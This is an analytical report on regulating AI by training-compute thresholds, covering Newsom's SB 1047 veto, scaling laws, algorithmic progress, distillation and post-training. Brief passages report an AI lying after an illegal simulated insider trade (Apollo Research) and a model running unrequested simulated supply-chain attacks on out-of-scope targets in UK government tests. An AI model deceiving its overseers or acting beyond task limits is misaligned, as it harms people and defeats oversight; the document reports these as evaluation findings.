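Leading developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so most figures are outside estimates. The AI Index put Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million. At the speed Meta reported, the run took around 26 million chip-hours, which would cost only $53 million at $2 an hour. The AI Index estimate implies a price of more than $6 an hour. The model was below the compute threshold anyway, but its estimated cost can fall on either side of $100 million depending on what counts as "average market prices".

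Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in mid-2024 that training runs costing about $1 billion were under way. By the formula above, a run of 10^27 operations would cost $1.4 billion on the chip in the table's second row and $560 million on the one in its last row. The largest runs would therefore remain well above both thresholds. The cost test could exclude only models just above 10^26 operations, from companies that train cheaply or start later.

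The Assembly committee described the models addressed by the bill as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Grok 3 would probably have been the first to meet both the compute and cost tests. If training it took 3 × 10^26 operations, it would have cost about $417 million at $2 per chip-hour, or half that if the chips ran at their 8-bit speed.

### The argument in the veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said the main question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computation or by their actual risks. He gave several reasons for rejecting the bill's cost and compute thresholds.

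The first is that a model's size does not show how dangerous it is. Smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. If so, a law covering only the largest models could lead the public to believe, wrongly, that the government had the technology under control.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted SB 1047 with Colorado's AI law, which regulates models according to the business sector or application.

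Finally, Newsom wrote that regulation must keep pace with the technology and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He cited federal and state agencies' work on measuring risks and more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous month.

He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state might have to act without Congress. He disagreed mainly about which models the rules should cover and what evidence should support them.

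Of the first two objections, one implies that the bill covered too few models, because small models can be just as dangerous, and the other that it covered too many, because large models often do harmless work. Regulating by measured capability or use could answer both, and this seems to be what Newsom had in mind. But neither objection shows that the largest models are safe enough to leave out. A law that covers one source of danger and misses another is still useful, unless it creates false confidence or its burden outweighs its benefit.

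### The replies

Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. According to Legal Dive, he also argued that companies building a very powerful technology would now face no binding restrictions from American policymakers, given the paralysis in Congress. Wiener was comparing SB 1047 with having no law, while Newsom compared it with a better law that did not yet exist.

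Supporters answered the objection about use more directly. Before the veto, Kagan had pointed out that causing catastrophic harm is already illegal, and that this would not stop a terrorist organisation with a sufficiently powerful model. Zvi Mowshowitz argued similarly in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build dangerous systems and the law only restricts what people do with them, nobody can enforce the restrictions on the users or on the systems.

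This is a good argument for the harms the bill dealt with. A general model that drafts emails can also answer questions about pathogens, so its most common use is a poor guide to the worst thing someone could do with it. The argument is much weaker for discrimination in hiring or misuse of medical data, where the harm depends on the setting and a regulator can deal with the employer or hospital. Newsom mentions both kinds of harm in his message without separating them, but SB 1047 covered only the first.

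Newsom also faulted the bill for looking only at the largest and most expensive models. The original performance test would have covered a general model that matched the leaders with much less compute, but Wiener had dropped it to meet objections from industry. Restoring that test would not have fully answered Newsom, since a specialised model for designing proteins could be dangerous and still do badly on general benchmarks.

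### Which premises later evidence bears on

Later evidence best supports Newsom's claim about smaller models. Within three months of his veto, DeepSeek released V3, a highly capable general model trained well below both thresholds. The Evo models that researchers used to design viable phages were also trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Newsom's wording was cautious, however, and the evidence does not yet show that small models are as dangerous as the largest ones. Nobody has published a confirmed case of an AI-designed human pathogen, and the loss-of-control incidents that the EU's AI Office asked about in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of company SB 1047 was meant to cover.

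Newsom was partly right about the bill's adaptability. The bill provided for annual updates, which he did not mention, but the agency could not lower the cost threshold or replace either measure with a better one. Prices have fallen since 2024, which makes this weakness more serious than it may have seemed at the time.

Experts whom Newsom had asked for advice addressed his demand for evidence in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They describe thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend ways to update both the numbers and the measures. They also argue that policymakers should use modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms. By that standard, the lack of a past catastrophe was not a sufficient reason to wait. The experts took no position on any particular bill.

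There is least evidence on whether SB 1047 would have held back innovation or given the public false confidence, because it never took effect. In September 2025, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

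## Does training compute show which models are dangerous?

All three laws rely on the idea that a model is more likely to be dangerous if it took more computation to train. Nobody has tested this directly, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Supporters instead argue for it in steps:

- More training compute lowers a model's prediction error.
- A model with a lower error can do more things, and do them better.
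- A model that can do more can cause more harm.
- A developer knows how much compute a model took before releasing it, and can estimate the amount before training.
- A developer can't cut the compute much without ending up with a worse model.

The claims about error, ability and harm are supposed to show that compute is a sign of danger, while those about timing and cost are reasons a regulator could use compute. The evidence is strong for some of these claims and thin for others.

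### Compute and prediction error

The link between compute and prediction error is the best established. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its error is smaller when it gives the actual next word a higher probability. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly led to smaller errors. Researchers call the curves that describe this relationship scaling laws.

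Scaling laws are less exact than the word "law" suggests. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that researchers often fit the curves to fewer than 100 models, since every data point requires a training run. Some results have been hard to reproduce under slightly different assumptions. A developer can use a scaling law to plan its next large run, but a lawmaker may need a forecast for models hundreds of times larger, where small errors in the curve add up.

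A new type of model could also change the relationship between compute and error altogether. Hooker doubts that any forecast based on the image-recognition methods used before 2012 would have held after the switch to deep neural networks that year. These are good reasons to distrust long-range forecasts, but they give little reason to doubt that more compute reduces error with today's methods.

### Prediction error and ability

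A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily useful or dangerous. To find out how compute relates to ability, researchers compare it with test scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and fitted this formula:

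ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here s is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100%. The period term covers improvements in methods that the whole field shares, the developer term covers a company's own advantages, and the model term covers whatever the other terms don't explain.

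The number 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, if everything else stays the same. A model that scored 20% would then score about 35%, one that scored 50% would score about 69%, and one that scored 90%, with less room to improve, would score about 95%.

Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, the developer about 14%, and features of individual models nearly half. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Two such models trained with the same compute could score 65% and 35% under the formula. The 41-fold difference is much larger than the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds.

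Compute seems to matter more for the leading models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. These are shares of a single model's performance, so they aren't directly comparable with the 32%, which concerns differences between models.

The figure for GPT-4.5 also depends on an estimate of its training compute, because OpenAI hasn't published the number. Mertens and colleagues report that the top models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 operations, judging by its published size and training data, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that would cost nearly $6 billion, more than OpenAI is estimated to have spent on all its research computing in 2024. The compute estimate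 is probably far too high, in which case some of the gains attributed to compute came from better methods. An error in one model's compute would affect the result for the full sample less.

Compute is a poorer guide to particular skills than to general ability, which MMLU-Pro measures. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a test of difficult mathematics, the gap in efficiency between models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute can help predict average results over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict the result on any single task.

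In one experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a mathematics test after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models like this still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects. This fits the claim that compute brings broader ability better than the claim that it brings any given ability. However, a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a model has a particular set of skills, and a high average score across subjects is only indirect evidence of them.

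Some skills also seem to appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are marked. A model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit answer right scores zero, the same as one that gets none right, so steady progress can look like a jump.

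That explanation may be correct, but it doesn't help a regulator much. Code that almost works may be useless to someone trying to break into a computer. A steady improvement in the model could therefore abruptly change what an attacker can do, and the scaling law for prediction error wouldn't show when that would happen.

### Ability and harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why a more capable model may be more dangerous. People can misuse it for more harmful purposes, and more people will rely on it in situations where mistakes have serious consequences. But they note that a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. There isn't enough data to tell which effect is larger.

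The amount of harm also depends on the world outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention the number and skill of people who want to cause harm, how well society can defend itself, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. A model that can find flaws in widely used software is more dangerous if criminals get it first than if the software's makers have had six months to use it for repairs, even though its training compute is the same in both cases.

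Training compute doesn't show what safety work a developer has done either. Hooker compares two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. That model poses a lower risk, but a compute threshold treats the two alike. One argument for the threshold is that people can sometimes remove safety training, especially if the developer has published the parameters, so a regulator has reason to ask what the underlying model can do.

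There is evidence that some harms increase with model size. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, according to research that Hooker cites, and are more likely to memorise and repeat rare pieces of private information. But these harms already occur in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so they give no reason to expect a change at either threshold.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the links from compute to error, from error to ability and from ability to risk are all imperfect. If each link had a high correlation of 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The real correlations are unknown, and the one between ability and risk could be much lower.

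### Why compute is convenient for a regulator

Developers usually know how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because they plan such runs carefully to avoid wasting money. But they can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have tried to forecast the test results, but the forecasts differ so much that they are probably unreliable. Even with a finished model, it is hard to prove that an ability is absent, because a different prompt or further training may bring it out.

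Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on the regulator's test without making it much less useful, but halving the training compute would produce a weaker model if the design and training method stayed the same.

The condition "with a given design and training method" matters because developers keep improving both. Heim and Koessler treat this as natural progress rather than an attempt to avoid regulation. A developer's intent would matter in deciding whether to punish it, but intent doesn't change the danger. If a better method produces a hazardous model below the threshold, the law doesn't cover it.

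Developers' plans have also become less informative, because a developer that extends post-training when the results are good may not know the final compute total when pre-training begins. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because post-training used so little and partly because scaling laws described only pre-training. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting post-training too. By then, DeepSeek-R1 had used about 20% of its compute for post-training. They wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

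### The defence of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter, to pick out a small number of models for closer examination. They don't claim that it measures risk. The regulator and the developer would then test those models, and the results would determine which safety measures the developer had to take. A company might have to protect a large model against theft from the start, but could relax its security if tests showed that the model was harmless.

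They propose matching the burden of a rule to the quality of the evidence behind it. A crude measure that is easy to apply, such as compute, can justify a modest duty like notifying the regulator or running tests, but a more burdensome restriction needs better evidence. They think most AI rules, including those on discrimination and copyright, shouldn't depend on compute at all.

Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and assesses the risk to wildlife more fully only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create.

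The comparison is useful but leaves out a difference. A contaminant's concentration is part of what makes it harmful, and a platform's number of users directly affects how many people it can harm. Training compute is further removed from the harm because it measures what went into making the model, and someone still has to find out what the model can do.

Pistillo and colleagues also see a threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny. They stress that a model may have dangerous abilities nobody has thought to test for. As an example of surprising behaviour, they cite a demonstration by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In a simulation, GPT-4 carried out an illegal insider trade and lied about it, though nobody had told it to do either. If tests can miss such things, it makes sense to look hardest at models larger than any before them.

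Pistillo and colleagues suggest that compute could matter even if the law sets no threshold. A court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm could consider training compute as one factor, alongside the model's abilities and safeguards. This would avoid a sharp line at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. But the ruling would come too late to prevent the harm in that case, and developers would be less certain what the law required of them.

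### Hooker's evidence against compute

Hooker, a computer scientist, concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that the thresholds are likely to fail. Her main evidence is that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B has 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B and easily outperforms it.

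She also examined results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Over about two years, the average daily best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. A growing number of larger models scored lower than the best small one.

These examples compare models by number of parameters, but the laws' compute thresholds are set in operations. By the usual formula and the developers' published token counts, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama-3 8B and about 4 × 10^23 for BLOOM. BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters but used less compute because it was trained on far less text. A supporter of compute thresholds would therefore expect BLOOM to do worse than Llama-3 8B.

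Falcon 180B is a better example for Hooker's argument. Training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Llama-3 8B, yet it performed worse. Llama-3 8B came out about seven months later, and its developer had better data and methods. The leaderboard results are harder to interpret because some of the rise may come from models trained on the test questions. Pistillo and colleagues mention this problem with benchmarks in general.

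Every model Hooker names whose compute can be calculated from published figures was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so no general threshold covers it. These examples show that compute is an unreliable way to rank models below the threshold, but not how well it separates them from models above it. Still, it would be surprising if an unreliable measure became reliable exactly at the threshold, and no lawmaker has published evidence that it does.

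Hooker suggests that extra compute may bring so little because models learn common patterns early in training and need much more compute to learn rare ones. A developer may therefore spend most of a large run on a small part of the data. This could also support treating compute as a sign of danger, since detailed knowledge of pathogens or obscure software is rare in ordinary text and may be what a larger run adds. No study seems to test this directly.

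### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes from asking different questions. Hooker asks whether compute is a good estimate of risk and whether a fixed threshold can reduce that risk. Heim and Koessler ask whether any other measure would be a better first filter. The answer to all three questions could be no. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they describe compute as a very crude proxy, and both sides want regulators to update the thresholds and also use other measures.

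Heim and Koessler expected any change in the relationship between compute and risk to be gradual, while Hooker thought it was already happening quickly. The growth of post-training within a year of both papers supports Hooker's view. The speed of change matters for the law because a legislature or regulator can take years to change a threshold.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the unpredictability of new abilities. Hooker argues that nobody can justify choosing 10^25 operations over another number if nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Pistillo and colleagues see the same uncertainty as a reason to examine the largest models before anyone knows what they can do. Both arguments seem right. Uncertainty can justify examining the largest models, but it doesn't show where lawmakers should set the threshold, so the choice will partly depend on how many models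 a regulator can examine.

Heim and Koessler criticise Hooker for neglecting the purpose of a filter and misdescribing some of the laws. Their point about filters is a fair reply to the complaint that a large model may be harmless, since later tests can clear it. It is much weaker against the complaint that a small model may be dangerous, because a model the filter misses may never be tested. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model itself, but the US executive order's interim test and SB 1047 had no such provision.

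Training compute is a sensible place to start looking when the main worry is an unknown ability in a general model more advanced than any before it. But a small specialised model may be enough for a known hazard, such as a tool for designing toxins, and a general compute threshold will probably miss it.

### GPT-5 and the weakening link

According to Erben and colleagues, the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened by 2025, even among leading models. They point to models that reason at length before answering, synthetic data from other models, self-play training, and frequent updates that make it hard to say when one model ends and another begins. They still consider compute the best available proxy before release, because they think the alternatives do worse on the qualities a regulator needs. But they recommend using it to find the most advanced models at a given time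 rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest example of the change. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

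Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so valuable that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

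At the price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, those sums would buy about 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The American thresholds would cover the first model but not the second, although they perform equally well. The EU threshold would cover both. These figures are not estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data and that it varies with the test.

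GPT-4.5 showed that the largest model isn't always the best. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but didn't clearly beat its best competitors.

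Heim and Koessler had predicted that better post-training was unlikely to let models match others pre-trained with "orders of magnitude more compute". GPT-5 is not a clear counterexample, because a tenfold saving is one order of magnitude. But it shows that post-training can make up for a difference in compute as large as the one between the EU threshold and the American ones.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was short of time, and because the new methods needed a lot of experiments and training data that would have been harder to manage at a larger scale. Developers were also increasing post-training compute so fast that the savings couldn't continue for much longer than a year. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, rather than concluding that compute had stopped mattering.

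The final training run also accounts for only part of the compute used to develop GPT-5. OpenAI's total computing budget for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Total development compute may still be what keeps a company in the lead, but none of the three laws measures it.

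### Where dangerous abilities appeared in 2026

For compute thresholds to give early warning, dangerous abilities should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. The most relevant cases from 2026 involve cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, a lower level, in February.

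The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then examined a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the limits of the task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depends on both a model's ability to carry out such an attack and its tendency to try, so it doesn't measure ability alone.

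The Institute also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models of its time, on simulated network attacks. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, estimated that Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length.

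There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the training compute of Astra or Mythos Preview. Judging by the size of earlier leading models, both probably exceeded 10^25 operations by a wide margin. The cases support the claim that dangerous cyber abilities appear first in the most capable general models. They can't show that these are also the models trained with the most compute, and GPT-5 is a reason not to assume so.

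Training compute is also a poor guide to danger in biology, where researchers used the comparatively small Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Even for general models, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any ability that appears in the leading models is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A regulator that watched only the largest models would therefore probably have less than a year to prepare for a danger it found in them.

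## How models below the threshold reach the same capabilities

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, took about a third of the compute needed for the EU presumption. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported are consistent with this total if the chips averaged about 33% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is ordinary for training a language model.

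DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed the other open-weight models of the time, including Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier and trained with more than eleven times as much compute. The EU presumption covers the Llama model but not V3.

V3 shows that models of similar general ability can fall on opposite sides of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Nobody has shown that either model is dangerous, so this doesn't prove that the threshold is under-inclusive, meaning that it misses models that pose the risk it is meant to catch. Developers can reach similar ability below the threshold by using better training methods, training on a larger model's outputs, adding post-training, or letting the finished model reason for longer.

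### Better training methods

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training data or ways to adjust the model's parameters. If reaching the same capability takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^24 the next, efficiency has tripled.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law in which prediction error depends on the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D), and then let both become more effective over time:

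error = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the models' results. If a were 0.5, a model built two years later would perform as if it had 2.7 times as many parameters. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates together determine how fast the compute needed for a fixed error falls.

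"Algorithmic progress in language models" gives a best estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. At the rounded rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later, a little more than GPT-3 took in 2020. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the cost of training would fall from about $14 million to about $500,000, even if chips got no cheaper.

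This estimate covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They assumed that the score depends on training compute (F) as follows:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The number k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its training methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, a developer without better methods would have needed about six times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)) to get the same improvement as one year's rise in b.

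The sixfold figure is much less certain than the formula suggests. The researchers could estimate k from only three families of Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain a year and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. They left out distilled models because those benefit from compute used on other models.

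Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gives an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once one developer has reached it. This "catch-up" rate, which includes gains from distillation and post-training, matters most for under-inclusion.

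Scher used a public index that averages ten benchmarks and tracked the smallest training run that had reached each level of the index so far. The compute needed to reach a level fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold in an average weighted by his confidence in each level. But the rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable. Newer models may also do well partly because developers have tuned them to the benchmarks. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

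| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | FLOP needed after three years for what once took 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), slow end of range | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), central estimate, rounded | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), central estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 |

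The last row is hard to believe. A single A100 chip running at full speed could perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in less than two days, and nobody has come close to matching a leading model from three years earlier with so little compute. The compute needed to reach a given capability probably can't keep falling for years as fast as it can over a few months. Ho and colleagues (2024) also warn that they found no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones.

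Simple comparisons suggest that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the implied improvement at two- to fivefold a year. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. Even at the start of that period, this amount was far below 10^25 FLOP, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

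The past rate may also be a poor guide to the future. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Developers can make that switch only once, so progress may come in occasional jumps. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the 72% figure depends on extrapolating the results to runs about 100,000 times larger.

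Better data may explain much of the rest. An Epoch AI post notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by a design that helps only at scale. Its author guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious range of two to six times.

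The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from June 2024. Even at the slowest rate in the table, 1.8-fold a year, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model of that time with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by mid-2027 and stay below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that training runs may eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulators could no longer use compute to control who trains one.

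The leading developers benefit from the same methods and have also increased their training compute about fivefold a year. A model below the threshold therefore tends to match the leaders' earlier models rather than their current ones. Its safety depends on whether those earlier capabilities were dangerous.

### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model trains on the answers of a larger one that has already learned which patterns matter. These answers are often cleaner and more detailed than ordinary web text, so the smaller model needs less training to learn the same things. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT.

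Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure such gains by how much more compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement by training the original model for longer or making it bigger. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after the improvement as an ordinary model trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ ÷ C.

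Training a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations improves its performance across a range of benchmarks by an estimated equivalent of about 10 times the training compute, but uses only about 2.5% more compute. A developer with a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would use about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP more to match a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on those benchmarks. The total would still be less than a third of the EU threshold.

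Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller model's total, but the compute used to generate private training data does. This is unlikely to push the smaller model over the threshold unless the developer generates a great deal of text. For example, a developer training a model the size of V3 on private text from a model with 400 billion active parameters would need more than 8 trillion tokens of that text to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is over half as much as V3's training data.

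Through distillation, a small model can approach the abilities of a larger one with much less compute, but copying the larger model's outputs gives it no obvious way to surpass that model. Somebody has to train the large model first, and its training compute may well be above the threshold. Its developer can make distillation harder by restricting access or forbidding the practice in its terms of use. These measures work poorly once the model's parameters are public.

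Distillation could also explain some of the differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much performance out of its compute as small developers, while DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's Phi models are known for heavy use of synthetic text. If that is the main reason for Microsoft's lead, DeepSeek's V3 was not unusually efficient, and other companies could do at least as well with less compute.

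### Post-training and DeepSeek-R1

Davidson and colleagues also studied other improvements made after pre-training. Matching most of them through additional training alone would take more than 5 times the training compute, and matching some would take more than 20 times. The improvements themselves usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. Several need no training but make the model more expensive to use.

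| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and mathematics texts | About 5 in science; more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Same |
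| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running the model as an agent that plans and corrects itself | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |

These gains are specific to the benchmarks. A model that learns to use a calculator gets better at arithmetic, whereas one with 20 times as much training compute would probably get better at nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' results, ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single number. The gains from different techniques also can't simply be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same mistakes.

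But a malicious user may need only a narrow gain. Someone who wants to break into a computer network doesn't need a model that is also better at unrelated tasks. Post-training is also cheap enough for people other than the original developer to do it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protections starting before a model reaches a capability known to be hazardous.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows how much post-training can add to a model below the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length. On many tests, R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which OpenAI had shown only four months earlier. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, but Epoch AI describes R1's as smaller. Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek's quick success to the general improvement in methods, possibly helped by a lot of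 distillation.

The EU counts post-training compute, which is one reply to the criticism that its threshold misses capable models. R1 still falls below the threshold. If post-training was about 20% of R1's total compute, as Erben and colleagues report, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To cross 10^25, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Some developers may reach that ratio as they extend reinforcement learning, and counting post-training would then matter more.

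DeepSeek's later models also stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match its benchmark score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticised his method forecast a similar figure of about 3 × 10^23. They disagreed about the evidence for a general rate, but both expected the compute to fall more than tenfold.

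### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

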